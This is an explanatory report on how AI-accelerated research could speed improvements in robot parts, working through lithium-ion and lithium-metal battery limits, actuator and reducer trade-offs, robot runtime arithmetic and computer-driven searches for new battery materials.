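# How fast AI research could improve robot batteries, actuators and materials

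## What a robot needs from its parts, and how a new part reaches it

A mobile robot carries its own battery, motors, gears between the motors and joints, sensors, and a frame that holds the rest together. These parts improve slowly. Sony brought the first lithium-ion cells to market in 1991, and over the next three decades the energy cells could store per kilogram a little more than doubled. Researchers now use AI to search for new materials, run laboratories and design mechanisms. If AI made research much faster, how soon would robots have better parts?

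Anyone who forecasts when robots could do physical work at scale needs to know how fast AI research could improve robot parts, because a company can copy a program in minutes but has to build every robot out of parts. That physical work includes soldiering and policing, which rulers have always depended on people to do. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that leaders who could replace soldiers and police with loyal machines would no longer need human supporters to seize power.

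Parts limit a robot that carries its own energy and has to stay upright more than they limit an arm that stands on a factory floor and runs on mains power. Some writers doubt that parts hold robots back at all, and think robots have lacked only a mind to steer them, which is fair for the factory arm. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that industrial arms have beaten human arms in precision and force for over half a century, and that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. But when Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues tested two-legged robots, they found that the drives suffered from wear, heat and wasted energy, and lost precision as they wore. They report these tests in *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (2026). They work at Fraunhofer IPA, a German manufacturing research institute, and the consultancy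 P3, and their paper is partly a pitch to European suppliers, which is a reason to be sceptical of its market forecasts and, to a lesser degree, its test findings.

### Inside a humanoid

A humanoid robot can have more than 40 separately driven axes, while a conventional industrial robot has up to seven. Each axis has an actuator, the device that moves the joint. It is usually an electric motor with a reducer, a precision gearbox that lowers the motor's speed to increase its torque, or turning force.

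A robot gets its energy from a battery pack, which consists of many cells (single sealed battery units) with their casing, cooling and electronics. The pack determines how long the robot can run, about two to four hours in current models, and the legs have to carry its weight at every step. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts battery modules at only 5 to 10 per cent of the cost of parts, and actuators at 40 to 60 per cent. A robot maker can therefore afford more expensive cells more easily than a car maker can.

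Motors limit strength and speed, and because they heat up, they also limit how long the robot can keep up a hard effort. Reducers limit precision and working life. Humanoids use three main types:

- In a strain-wave reducer, an oval plug presses a thin, flexible toothed cup against a rigid ring. It gives high gear ratios with almost no play, but the cup fatigues under continuous heavy load.
- A planetary reducer has small gears circling a central one. It wastes less energy and takes more torque, at the price of some play between the teeth.
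- A cycloidal reducer rolls a lobed disc around inside a ring. It stands up well to shocks, costs more to make and vibrates at high speed.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) count 20 to 40 reducers in a typical humanoid and consider them the part most likely to run short if production increased rapidly.

Bearings let the joints turn with little friction. A humanoid needs many bearings, which add to its cost and shorten its life as they wear. In some legs, the motor turns a screw that pushes a rod in and out. These screws are hard to make, and suppliers can expand only as fast as they can get high-precision grinding machines. Cameras and laser scanners are mature, thanks largely to the car industry, but touch sensors drift and wear out, which limits what the hands can do. The hands are the most expensive part of the robot. The best have about 24 independent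 movements and can cost more than $70,000. The frame, mostly aluminium or steel, accounts for much of the robot's weight and determines which falls it can survive. Magnesium, titanium and fibre composites would make the frame lighter but more expensive.

Other kinds of robot need these parts in different proportions. A quadruped has no hands and balances more easily than a humanoid, and some models carry up to 180 kg, according to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026). It also needs fewer small precision reducers, and Denain and Rivière's parts list for it includes no screws. A typical small drone drives its propellers directly from the motor shafts, without reducers. Its motors must hold it up throughout a flight, so battery weight matters more than in any walking robot, and better cells would help drones more than any other improved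 part. These differences matter especially for military forecasts. The analyst Urbanski, as summarised by the peace-research site Vision of Humanity, expects most military robots to scout, clear mines and carry supplies, and much of that work needs no humanoid.

### How a lithium-ion cell works

A cell has two electrodes that store lithium, separated by an electrolyte that carries lithium ions. The negative electrode is usually graphite. The positive electrode is a compound such as lithium iron phosphate or an oxide of nickel, manganese and cobalt. During discharge, lithium in the graphite gives up electrons and becomes ions, which cross the electrolyte. The electrons cannot pass through the electrolyte, so they flow through the motor circuit, where they power the motor, and rejoin the ions in the positive electrode. Charging drives the ions and electrons back to the graphite.

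The energy in a cell is the charge it moves multiplied by its voltage. For example, the small open-source humanoid in *AGILOped* (2025) has two batteries of 26.1 volts and 4.5 ampere-hours each. Together they store 2 × 26.1 × 4.5, or about 235 watt-hours (Wh).

Engineers then divide by weight to get specific energy (Wh/kg) or by volume to get energy density (Wh/L). The result depends heavily on which parts they count. Only the active material in the electrodes stores energy. *A non-academic perspective on the future of lithium-based batteries* (Frith, Lacey and Ulissi, 2023) explains that metal foils, separator, electrolyte and packaging can make up half of a cell's weight or more. The pack adds further weight that stores no energy. In a good car design, iron-phosphate cells of about 160 Wh/kg make a pack of about 135 Wh/kg. A figure for active material alone can therefore be more than double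 the figure for the pack a robot carries.

Frith and colleagues report that Sony's 1991 cell stored 120 Wh/kg and that the best mass-produced cells of 2023 stored 270 or more. Energy density therefore grew by an average of 2 to 3 per cent a year, a useful baseline for judging any claim of acceleration. Most humanoids carry ordinary cells of about 200 Wh/kg, of types developed for electric cars.

Cells also age. On the first charge, the electrolyte reacts at the surface of the graphite and leaves a thin film. The film protects the electrode from further attack, but it keeps thickening slowly, which uses up lithium. A cell's cycle life is the number of charges and discharges it survives before it loses a set share of its capacity, often 20 per cent. Its calendar life is the number of years it lasts.

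### How a motor and a reducer move a joint

Suppose a 30 kg robot stands on one leg, with the knee bent so that its weight acts 15 cm from the joint. Torque is force times distance, so the knee must supply 30 × 9.81 × 0.15, or about 44 newton-metres (Nm). Frey and colleagues note that the ground can push on a running quadruped with a force of three times its body weight. At three times the load, the knee in our example would have to supply about 130 Nm.

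A motor small enough to fit in a knee produces only a fraction of that, but it spins fast. A reducer with a ratio of N multiplies the torque by N, minus some loss to friction, and divides the speed by N. *X2-N* (2026), which describes a humanoid that can walk and roll, lists four actuators. The last column, torque density, is peak torque divided by mass.

| Actuator | Some of its joints | Mass (g) | Gear ratio | Peak torque (Nm) | Peak speed (rpm) | Torque density (Nm/kg) |
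|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R90 | hip, knee, waist | 990 | 16 | 120 | 105 | 121 |
| R57 | shoulder roll | 370 | 40 | 30 | 110 | 81 |
| R52 | ankle roll | 360 | 36 | 20 | 130 | 56 |
| R52-U | ankle pitch, elbow | 410 | 72 | 40 | 65 | 98 |

The R52 and the R52-U appear to share a motor, since both sets of figures imply about 0.56 Nm at 4,680 rpm before the gears. Doubling the gear ratio doubled the torque, halved the speed and added 50 g. This raised torque density by three quarters without any better magnet or winding, so a claim about torque density means little without the corresponding speed. *RAIPAL* (2026), on a new humanoid arm, says this trade-off usually produces arms that are either "strong and slow" or "fast and weak".

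A higher gear ratio increases friction and the rotor's inertia as measured at the joint. That inertia grows with the square of the ratio, so the R52-U's rotor resists a sudden push four times as strongly as the R52's. When the foot strikes the ground, a highly geared joint cannot give way, and the gear teeth take the shock. Many recent legged robots therefore have wide, flat motors with low gear ratios.

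Low ratios have a drawback too, because the motor must produce more torque and therefore runs hotter. Torque rises in proportion to current, but the heat in the windings rises with the square of the current, so three times the torque means nine times the heat. Even a robot standing still with bent knees draws current and warms up. For this reason, *AGILOped*'s designers chose a compact actuator with a higher ratio, whose motor turns faster and runs cooler, over a flat 7:1 model with similar peak torque and twice the weight. Designers also mix ratios within one leg. The biped in *Comparative Study on Agility, Efficiency, and Impact Absorption of Bipedal Robots* (2026) has a 25:1 cycloidal reducer at the hip and 7:1 planetary reducers for the joints below it, where belts and linkages add further reduction.

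### Why weight compounds

A heavier ankle actuator adds to the load on the rest of the robot. The knee has to lift it, so the knee needs a stronger and heavier motor. The hip has to swing both, the frame has to hold them, and the battery pack has to power all the motors. *Oncilla robot* (2018) describes a small example, in which added joints, sensors and on-board batteries took a quadruped design from 1.1 kg to 5.1 kg. The extra weight required stiffer leg springs, which in turn required a stronger actuator to flex the leg.

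As a rough estimate, if each added kilogram requires f kilograms of extra motor, frame and battery pack, those parts require another f² kilograms, and so on. The total increase, including the original kilogram, is 1/(1 − f) kilograms. If f were 0.5, for example, adding one kilogram would make the robot two kilograms heavier.

Position matters as much as weight, because the effort of swinging a mass grows with the square of its distance from the joint. *Design and Analysis of a Nonlinear Parallel Mechanism Coupling* (Kumar, Peters and colleagues, 2026) describes a 6.1 kg leg built with its ankle motors near the hip, where they drive the ankle through belts, gears and rods. The thigh weighs 4.07 kg, the shank 0.70 kg, and the ankle and foot together only 0.30 kg. The ankle is 58 cm below the hip and the leg's centre of mass only 11.4 cm below it, so a kilogram at the ankle would take about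 26 times as much effort to swing as a kilogram at the centre of mass. The drawback is that the belts pass the knee, so bending the knee also moves the ankle unless the ankle motors compensate. To save weight low on the leg, the designers of ARTEMIS, a humanoid that plays football, gave up the joint that tilts the foot sideways (*A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer*, 2025).

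Measurements on people show a similar effect, though muscles are not motors. *Transtibial limb loss does not increase metabolic cost in three-dimensional computer simulations* cites an experiment in which adding 0.5, 1 and 2 kg to each foot raised the energy used in walking by 2.9, 6.7 and 16 per cent. *How peak knee loads are affected by changing the mass* found that each 1 per cent of body weight added per foot raised the peak force in the knee by about 6 per cent early in the step.

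Weight savings also compound. A lighter battery pack allows lighter legs, which need less energy, so the pack can be made lighter still. But the maker has to redesign the robot to get these further savings, because fitting a lighter pack into an existing body gives only the first one.

### From physical limit to finished robot

A new cell, magnet or gear passes through seven stages on its way into a robot.

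1. Physical limit: researchers work out the most that a material or mechanism could deliver, such as the energy in a kilogram of active material.
2. Candidate: they pick a compound, alloy or design that might come near the limit and that somebody could make.
3. Laboratory sample: a team makes a few grams or a single prototype and measures it.
4. Durability test: testers charge, load, heat and flex the part until it fails or reaches its target life.
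5. Qualification: the part goes through the tests and approvals that a buyer requires before accepting it for production.
6. Factory: a company buys machinery, builds or converts a plant, and works to cut the share of faulty parts.
7. Robot design: engineers redraw the robot around the part and test the whole machine.

These stages don't always happen in the order listed. Companies start on a factory before qualification ends, and a failure at one stage sends people back to an earlier one. Samples also often make a material look better than it is. Frith and colleagues note that routine laboratory cells contain a large excess of lithium and electrolyte, so a short life may show up only in a realistic cell.

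Some mixture of thinking, equipment and elapsed time limits progress at every stage. Thinking includes choosing a compound, designing a gear and interpreting test data. It dominates the first two stages and much of the last, and AI can speed it up directly. Equipment means furnaces, test benches and production machinery. Money buys more of it, and good software can get more out of each experiment, but each furnace can process only a limited number of samples a day, and additional furnaces have to be built.

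Elapsed time is the hardest of the three to reduce. A cell that takes three hours to discharge and three to charge needs 250 days for 1,000 cycles. A laboratory with a thousand test channels can test a thousand cells at once, but each still takes 250 days. Software can shorten the test only by predicting its result from the early cycles, and the buyer then has to trust the prediction. Durability testing and qualification are mostly elapsed time. The mix of the three in a stage limits how much faster the stage can get. If thinking takes up a third of the time, for example, making it instant would make the stage only one and a half times as fast. Factories involve all three, and Denain and Rivière estimate that even with unlimited money a new robot plant would take six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

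## Working out how much energy a battery can hold and how long a robot can run

The weights of the atoms in a battery limit how much energy it can store per kilogram, because each lithium ion that crosses a cell sends exactly one electron through the motor. Finished packs made from the best mass-produced cells reach about half of that limit. Other chemistries have higher limits, and laboratories have built cells that store more than twice as much energy per kilogram as any in mass production, but those cells wear out quickly.

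### From electrode capacity to specific energy

An electrode's capacity is the charge that one gram of it can store, in milliampere-hours (mAh/g). A mole of lithium ions carries 26,801 mAh. Graphite holds at most one lithium atom for every six carbon atoms, and six moles of carbon weigh 72 grams, so its capacity cannot exceed 26,801 / 72, or 372 mAh/g. The nickel-rich oxide in the positive electrode could in theory deliver 274 mAh/g. But *Leading the Pack* (Bergschneider, Ke et al., 2026), a review of batteries for humanoids, explains that the oxide degrades quickly if the cell uses more than about three quarters of its lithium. Its usable capacity is therefore about 200 mAh/g.

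The two electrodes have to hold the same charge. Moving one ampere-hour takes 2.7 g of graphite and 5.0 g of oxide, so the pair stores 130 mAh per gram. If C₋ and C₊ are the capacities of the two electrodes and V is the average voltage, then

specific energy = V / (1/C₋ + 1/C₊)

At 3.7 volts, a capacity of 130 Ah/kg gives about 480 Wh/kg of active material. The oxide in the positive electrode makes up 65 per cent of that weight, so a better negative electrode helps less than its capacity alone suggests.

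No real cell has perfectly matched electrodes. Nepal and Dhakal (2026), in *Silicon Anodes for Next‐Generation Li‐Ion Batteries*, allow for 10 per cent more capacity on the graphite side, to keep lithium from plating out as metal during charging, and for graphite sheets that extend 5 per cent beyond the oxide. With these allowances and a practical graphite capacity of 360 mAh/g, the figure drops to about 450 Wh/kg. They then assume that active material makes up 70 per cent of the cell's weight, which gives 315 Wh/kg. For cylindrical car cells, the format many robots use, they cite a share of about 63 per cent, which gives 284 Wh/kg. This is close to the 270 Wh/kg that Frith and colleagues reported for the best mass-produced cells.

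| Stage | Specific energy (Wh/kg) |
|---|---|
| Active material, perfectly matched | 480 |
| With spare graphite | 450 |
| Cylindrical cell, 63% active material | 284 |
| Pack, 84% of the cell figure | 240 |

The last row uses the pack-to-cell ratio of the iron-phosphate car pack described earlier, which is probably too high here. High-nickel cells need more cooling and protection, and Frith and colleagues note that pack makers also leave part of these cells' capacity unused so that they last longer. The losses are greater by volume, and Bergschneider and colleagues estimate that a humanoid's pack keeps only 33 to 60 per cent of its cells' volumetric energy density once the designer has added cooling, electronics and safety parts.

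### Silicon and lithium metal

Silicon can take up 3.75 lithium atoms per silicon atom, giving it a capacity of 3,579 mAh/g, nearly ten times graphite's. It also lowers the cell's voltage by about 0.27 volts. With the same oxide, the formula gives 650 Wh/kg of active material, only 35 per cent more than with graphite.

Silicon swells by about 300 per cent when fully charged. The swelling cracks the particles and tears their protective surface film, and each repair of the film uses up lithium. Designers therefore use only part of silicon's capacity. With 30 per cent of that capacity in use, Nepal and Dhakal calculate 395 Wh/kg for a cell, and *Production of high-energy Li-ion batteries comprising silicon-containing anodes* gives a separate estimate of 388. Under Nepal and Dhakal's assumptions, even ideal silicon would leave the cell below 500. Some prototypes have reached 500, but possibly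 because they use very thin foils and separators, which can make a cell weaker and less safe. In 2023 Frith and colleagues listed silicon cells from the start-up Amprius at 360 to 500 Wh/kg, with lives of 200 to 1,200 cycles.

Long life is hard to achieve because small losses of usable lithium compound with each cycle. If a fraction r of the lithium remains usable after each cycle, the fraction left after n cycles is rⁿ. A cell that keeps 99.9 per cent each time falls to about 82 per cent after 200 cycles. To have the same amount left after 1,000 cycles, it has to keep 99.98 per cent each time. Cells containing silicon also age when they aren't being used. Nepal and Dhakal say they typically degrade within one to two years, while graphite cells can last more than 15.

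Lithium metal needs no host material, so its capacity is about 3,860 mAh/g. With the same oxide and a slightly higher voltage, the ceiling is about 730 Wh/kg of active material, or 980 if the oxide could release all its lithium. Lithium-rich oxides hold even more. *A 700 W⋅h⋅kg−1 Rechargeable Pouch Type Lithium Battery* describes a cell that stored 711 Wh/kg and 1,654 Wh/L, using a lithium-rich electrode, a thin sheet of lithium and very little electrolyte. According to Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the degradation complexity of ultrahigh-energy lithium metal batteries*, prototypes with this energy density last just a few cycles.

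Cells with lower specific energy last longer. *Delocalized electrolyte design enables 600 Wh kg−1 lithium metal pouch cells* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 604 Wh/kg cell that ran for 100 cycles. Electric & Hybrid Vehicle Technology International reports a 551 Wh/kg cell that kept 80 per cent of its capacity after 180 cycles, and *Malleable textured Li for practical lithium metal batteries* (2026) reports a 427 Wh/kg cell that kept 84 per cent after 420. These cells differ in many other ways, but Deng and colleagues offer a reason for the pattern. Each time a cell charges, lithium settles unevenly on the metal surface, and some of it loses electrical contact. Spare lithium makes up for the loss, so the cell's capacity looks stable until the spare runs out, then drops suddenly. Designers seeking record specific energy remove the spare lithium because it adds weight.

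Huang and colleagues also built a whole pack, which matters more to a robot maker. It held 3.9 kWh at 481 Wh/kg, about twice the pack figure in the table above. They report stability over 25 cycles, which a robot that charges once a day would complete in less than a month.

### Lithium-sulfur and lithium-air

Both these chemistries do without the heavy metal oxide. In a lithium-sulfur cell, lithium reacts with sulfur to form lithium sulfide, which stores 1,167 mAh/g at a little over 2 volts. The theoretical maximum is therefore about 2,600 Wh/kg of active material. According to Bergschneider and colleagues, full cells have reached around 500 Wh/kg so far. They list weak cycling stability as one drawback but don't give a number of cycles. The main cause is that sulfur compounds drift across the cell and react with the lithium metal. The cells are also bulky for the energy they hold, which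 is a disadvantage in a robot's crowded torso.

A lithium-air cell takes in oxygen from its surroundings to form lithium peroxide, so it gets heavier as it discharges. Its maximum specific energy is about 3,460 Wh/kg, including the mass of the oxygen, which makes up 70 per cent of the peroxide. The reaction is hard to reverse, and Bergschneider and colleagues give neither a specific energy nor a cycle life for a finished cell.

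| Electrodes | Ceiling, active material (Wh/kg) | Best cell (Wh/kg) | Its cycle life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite and nickel-rich oxide | 480 | 270 or more, mass-produced | about 1,000 required for cars |
| Silicon and nickel-rich oxide | 650 | 500, prototype | 200 to 1,200 for cells of 360 to 500 Wh/kg |
| Lithium metal and nickel-rich oxide | 730 to 980 | 618, laboratory | at least 90 |
| Lithium metal and lithium-rich oxide | about 1,000, counting only the oxide | 711, laboratory | a few |
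| Lithium and sulfur | 2,600 | about 500, laboratory | no figure, weak |
| Lithium and air | 3,460 | no figure | no figure |

### Laboratory records, pilot cells and mass production

A forecaster should plan around the cells that factories already make, at about 250 to 270 Wh/kg, and treat pilot cells as possible successors. Scientific American's *Solid-state batteries have reached a make-or-break moment* compares two American makers of solid-state lithium-metal batteries. QuantumScape claims up to 301 Wh/kg and 844 Wh/L for cells from its pilot line. Factorial, whose cells Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis are testing in cars, claims 391 Wh/kg and 748 Wh/L. Both companies' figures are far below the laboratory records. Neither company has reached car-scale production, largely because solid electrolytes are hard to make thin and free of defects at high speed.

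Chinese companies make bolder claims about cells for robots. Gasgoo's *Will Robots Be the First to Sample Solid-State Batteries?* reports 400 Wh/kg from Farasis Energy and over 450 Wh/kg from CALB, which planned to deliver thousands of robot-scale products by the last quarter of 2026. These figures come from the companies themselves, and "solid-state" has no settled definition. Scientific American reports that most batteries sold as solid-state contain some liquid. It also reports that Donut Lab, a Finnish start-up, announced a solid-state cell with about double the usual energy density, and that outside experts later presented evidence that it was a good lithium-ion cell with liquid inside.

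Robots may still get such cells before most cars do. At the $100 per kWh that Bergschneider and colleagues cite, the cells for a 2 kWh pack cost about $200. If solid-state cells cost three to five times as much, as Gasgoo supposes, the robot's price rises by $400 to $800.

### How long a robot runs

Running time is the energy in the pack divided by the average power the robot draws:

running time = pack energy / (walking power + computing power)

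Computing power here means the power used by the processors, sensors, radios and motor electronics, which draw current whether or not the robot moves. Walking power is c × m × g × v, where m is the robot's mass, g is 9.81 m/s², v is its speed and c is its cost of transport, the energy it uses per metre divided by its weight.

A 70 kg robot walking at 1 m/s with a cost of transport of 0.5 draws about 340 W for walking. If computing takes another 150 W, the total is 490 W, and a 2 kWh pack lasts 4.1 hours. The assumed cost of transport is somewhat optimistic, since measurements on *X2-N* imply values between about 0.4 and 1, after subtracting the power the robot used while standing still.

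Robots use considerable power even when standing still. X2-N drew 74 W while its joints did almost no mechanical work. *Stay Seated* (2026) describes a humanoid that learned to move about on a wheeled chair. The robot drew 111 W standing and 101 W sitting, so sitting down would stretch its 421 Wh battery from 3.8 hours to only 4.2. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* lists a runtime of about 90 minutes for the four-legged Spot on a 564 Wh battery, and 180 minutes with its motors off, so about half its power goes to things other than its motors.

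Humanoid makers claim running times of three to five hours on their own pages. Boston Dynamics (2026) lists four hours for its 90 kg Atlas, or two with heavy lifting. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* reports five hours "at peak performance" for the Figure 03. Unitree lists about three hours for the H2 Plus. MyBotShop's *Unitree H2*, a reseller's guide, lists the basic H2's weight as about 70 kg, the same as the robot in the example. Dividing pack energy by running time gives the average power these claims imply.

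| Robot | Pack (kWh) | Running time (hours) | Implied average power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | – | 4, or 2 with heavy lifting | – |
| Figure 03 | 2.3 | 5 | 460 |
| Unitree H2 Plus | 0.97 | about 3 | 320 |
| Spot (four-legged) | 0.56 | about 1.5 | 380 |

Makers rarely specify what the robot does during those hours, though the activity greatly affects runtime. *Humanoid Robots Near Commercialization as Solid-State Batteries Advance* (TrendForce, 2026) lists only about two hours of movement for Tesla's Optimus Gen2 on 2.3 kWh, which implies an average power draw of about 1,150 W. Gasgoo lists six hours for GAC's GoMate and four to five for the T800, both of which use batteries marketed as solid-state.

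### What better cells would add

The 2 kWh pack in the example contains 8 kg of cells at 250 Wh/kg. The same weight of 400 Wh/kg cells would hold 3.2 kWh and run the robot for 6.5 hours. The designer could instead keep the pack at 2 kWh and remove 3 kg of cells, but this would cut walking power by only about 15 W and add less than ten minutes of runtime. Redesigning the rest of the robot to be lighter as well would add a few more minutes.

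The space available for the battery also limits how much energy a robot can carry. At 650 Wh/L, the original cells take up 3.1 litres. In the same space, cells like Factorial's would hold 2.3 kWh and run the robot for 4.7 hours. QuantumScape's would hold 2.6 kWh and run it for 5.3 hours, although they store much less energy per kilogram than Factorial's. If a robot has no spare room in its torso, its designers should therefore choose cells by energy per litre.

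An eight-hour shift at 490 W takes 3.9 kWh, which 8 kg of cells could supply at 490 Wh/kg. Bergschneider and colleagues put the requirement much higher, at 10 to 20 kWh, because they are considering heavy manual work. They note that packs of about 3 kWh last a couple of hours at best under load. Even at 400 Wh/kg, 10 kWh would require 25 kg of cells.

### Swapping, charging, cables and lower power

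The share of the day a robot can work matters more to a factory owner than its hours per charge. Denser cells don't change that share if the charger stays the same, since a pack that holds more energy takes longer to fill. The table compares the options for the example robot, assuming a charger that fills 2 kWh in 1.5 hours, the time Boston Dynamics gives for Atlas.

| Option | Hours per charge | Share of time working |
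|---|---|---|
| Present pack | 4.1 | 73% |
| 400 Wh/kg cells, equal mass | 6.5 | 73% |
| 15-minute charging | 4.1 | 94% |
| Three-minute battery swap | 4.1 | 99% |
| 31% less walking power | 5.2 | 78% |
| Walking power divided by 2.3 | 6.7 | 82% |
| Power cable | no limit | 100% |

Swapping packs gives most of the benefit of a perfect battery with existing cells. Boston Dynamics says Atlas walks to a station, changes its own batteries in three minutes and returns to work. Bergschneider and colleagues report that Figure 02 robots worked on car production lines over 11 months, with pack changes during ten-hour shifts. Tiangong Ultra needed three swaps to win Beijing's 2025 half-marathon for robots in 2 hours 40 minutes. The drawbacks are the cost of stations and spare packs, and the lack of a standard pack that fits different makers' robots. Cycle life also matters more, because a robot that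 works around the clock on two packs charges each about three times a day and would use up 1,000 cycles in less than a year.

Swapping works badly far from a station. A robot on patrol or with an army unit would have to carry spare packs or have them delivered, and each spare 2 kWh pack adds at least 8 kg. Specific energy and performance in the cold are most valuable in these uses. A 707 Wh/kg laboratory cell made by a team from Nankai University and the Shanghai Institute of Space Power-Sources still delivered about 400 Wh/kg at −50 °C, according to ESS News' *Chinese team reports hydrofluorocarbon electrolyte for 700 Wh/kg lithium battery* (2026). The article does not report the cell's cycle life.

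LG Energy Solution sells a cylindrical cell for robots that charges in about 15 minutes. Charging a 2 kWh battery that quickly takes at least 8 kW, four times the 2 kW that Figure gives for its fast charging, and the robot has to get rid of the heat. Frequent fast charging also ages cells faster. A power cable removes the energy limit, but it restricts the robot's reach and can tangle, so it suits robots that stay at one workstation.

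Cutting power use may be the improvement that AI can deliver soonest, because much of the work is in software. In *ECO* (2026), researchers trained a walking controller with an explicit limit on energy and ran it on BRUCE, a small humanoid. Its motors used about 2.3 times less power than with a standard learned controller, and about six times less than with model-predictive control, which plans each step by calculation. If the smaller of these gains carried over to the 70 kg robot, it would add as much running time as 400 Wh/kg cells. It may well not carry over, because BRUCE's motors drew only about 2.5 W and the test covered only walking. *The Duke Humanoid* (2024) reports a smaller gain, a 31 per cent cut in cost of transport, from preliminary tests of a controller that lets the legs swing more freely.

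Using wheels where the floor allows saves more energy than either. At a commanded speed of 1 m/s, X2-N used about a fifth as much energy per metre when rolling as when walking. Robots also use less power than they used to. Honda's 50 kg ASIMO drew 600 to 900 W with its motors switched on, according to *Stair Climbing Stabilization of the HRP-4 Humanoid Robot using Whole-body Admittance Control* (2018).

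### Fixed limits and open distances

Research cannot change the charge on a lithium ion or the mass of an atom, so every electrode material has a maximum capacity. Graphite already delivers 360 of its possible 372 mAh/g, which leaves little room for improvement. Metal-oxide positive electrodes can store at most roughly 1,000 Wh per kilogram of oxide, which limits a cell that is three quarters active material to about 750 Wh/kg. Laboratory records are already just over 700 Wh/kg. A 1,000 Wh/kg cell would therefore need sulfur, air or some other chemistry that doesn't use metal oxide.

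Cycle life has no comparable limit. A lithium-metal cell that loses 0.1 per cent of its lithium per cycle would last five times as long if it lost 0.02 per cent, and no known physical law prevents that. A better electrolyte, coating or solid separator could achieve it, and the number of possible recipes is enormous. Walking could also use less energy. Moving a weight across level ground takes no energy in principle, so nearly all of the 340 W in the example goes into friction, heat and impacts that better joints and controllers could reduce.

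## Searching for new materials by computer

Laboratories cannot make every possible electrolyte or coating, so researchers search by computer first. They start with thousands or millions of hypothetical crystals, estimate the properties of each, and send the most promising few to a laboratory. AI has made these searches much faster, and they now produce more candidates than anyone can test. Laboratory results have been much weaker. When chemists tried compounds from two of the best-known searches, they made one that conducted lithium poorly and one that was already known.

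### From a target to a short list

A search by Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, followed the usual order. The team wanted a solid electrolyte, the layer that replaces the liquid in a solid-state battery. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing*, describe the steps:

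1. State the target. A solid electrolyte has to let lithium ions through, block electrons and survive the voltages at both electrodes.
2. Generate candidates. The team took known crystal structures and swapped in other elements with the same charge, drawing on a list of 54.
3. Estimate stability. A machine-learned model predicted which crystals would hold together instead of breaking down into other compounds.
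4. Estimate performance. Fast models predicted whether each stable crystal would block electrons and withstand the voltages. Slower quantum-chemical calculations checked the survivors, and simulations measured how easily lithium moved through them.
5. Filter for cost and practicality. The team dropped compounds that contained costly elements such as scandium, were too stiff to press closely against an electrode, or were too dense.
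6. Pass a short list to the laboratory.

| Stage of the search | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Known structures with elements swapped | 32,598,079 |
| Predicted to be stable | 589,609 |
| Contain enough lithium and block electrons | 8,795 |
| Withstand the voltages | 583 |
| Let lithium move easily | 147 |
| Cheap, soft and light enough | 23 |

The fastest calculations come first because the methods take such different amounts of time. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026) puts a quantum-chemical estimate of stability at hours per material, a machine-learned one at minutes, and an experiment at days. At an hour each, quantum calculations on all 32.6 million candidates would have taken a thousand machines almost four years. The actual search took a thousand machines less than 80 hours, or under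 nine seconds of machine time per candidate.

### How a computer judges stability

Most searches use density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-chemical method that approximates a crystal's energy from the distribution of its electrons. A machine-learned potential is a model, usually a neural network, that researchers train on many DFT results. It predicts the crystal's energy and the force on each atom from the positions of the atoms. Software can use these predictions to shift the atoms until the forces vanish, or to simulate their motion at a chosen temperature and record how far the lithium ions travel.

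A crystal is stable only if the same atoms can't reach a lower energy as a mixture of other compounds. Suppose that elements A and B form a known compound AB, with an energy 1 electronvolt (eV) per atom below that of the pure elements, and that a search turns up a candidate, A₃B, at −0.45 eV per atom. A mixture with half of the same atoms in AB and half in pure A would average −0.50 eV per atom. The candidate is 0.05 eV, or 50 millielectronvolts (meV), per atom above the mixture. This gap is called its energy above the convex hull. The hull is the lowest energy that known compounds, alone or mixed, can reach at each composition, so a crystal on the hull has a gap of zero.

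The gap depends on which competing compounds researchers know. If someone discovered A₂B at −0.80 eV per atom, a mixture of A₂B and A would average −0.60 eV per atom, and the candidate's gap would triple to 150 meV.

Schlesinger and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about half of the crystals in the main database of experimentally reported structures are on the hull, and that 90 per cent of the others are within 67 meV of it. Many searches accept candidates up to 100 meV above the hull, partly because slightly unstable materials can be useful. *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices* (2026) gives the example of hafnium oxide, whose ferroelectric form has uses in electronics even though it is typically 50 meV above the ordinary form.

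Small errors matter on this scale. The potential in the Microsoft search had an error of about 30 meV per atom on test data. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (Recatala-Gomez, Dai and colleagues, 2026) notes that a learned potential cannot be more accurate than the DFT results it was trained on, and that it may fail on disordered crystals, which differ from its training examples.

### Generative models and language-model agents

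Swapping elements in known crystals produces only variations on known structures, while a generative model proposes structures directly. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) explain in *A generative model for inorganic materials design* that Microsoft's MatterGen works much like an AI image generator. They took 607,683 stable structures, scrambled the elements, positions and repeating unit of each crystal step by step, and trained a network to reverse the scrambling. To make a new crystal, the network starts from a random arrangement and refines it step by step. Further training on crystals with a known property steers the output towards a target value of that property.

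This merges the first two steps of a search, because the target now shapes the candidates. Zeni and colleagues looked for crystals that strongly resist compression, with a bulk modulus above 400 gigapascals (GPa). With 180 DFT property calculations, MatterGen found 106, while screening existing candidates found 40. Researchers have since tried to waste fewer calculations. *AI designs new materials with fewer calculations* (Papageorgiou, 2026) reports that MatInvent, from the Swiss university EPFL, learns to hit a target property with less computing and labelled data. *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world* (Winn, 2026) describes CrysVCD, an MIT add-on that makes generative models propose more stable and practical crystals.

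Language-model agents can connect the steps of a search by picking elements, running the simulation software, choosing the next candidate and writing a recipe for the laboratory. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes a team of agents that runs complex simulations from start to finish, which opens the method to more scientists. Agents save people time, but each calculation takes as long as before.

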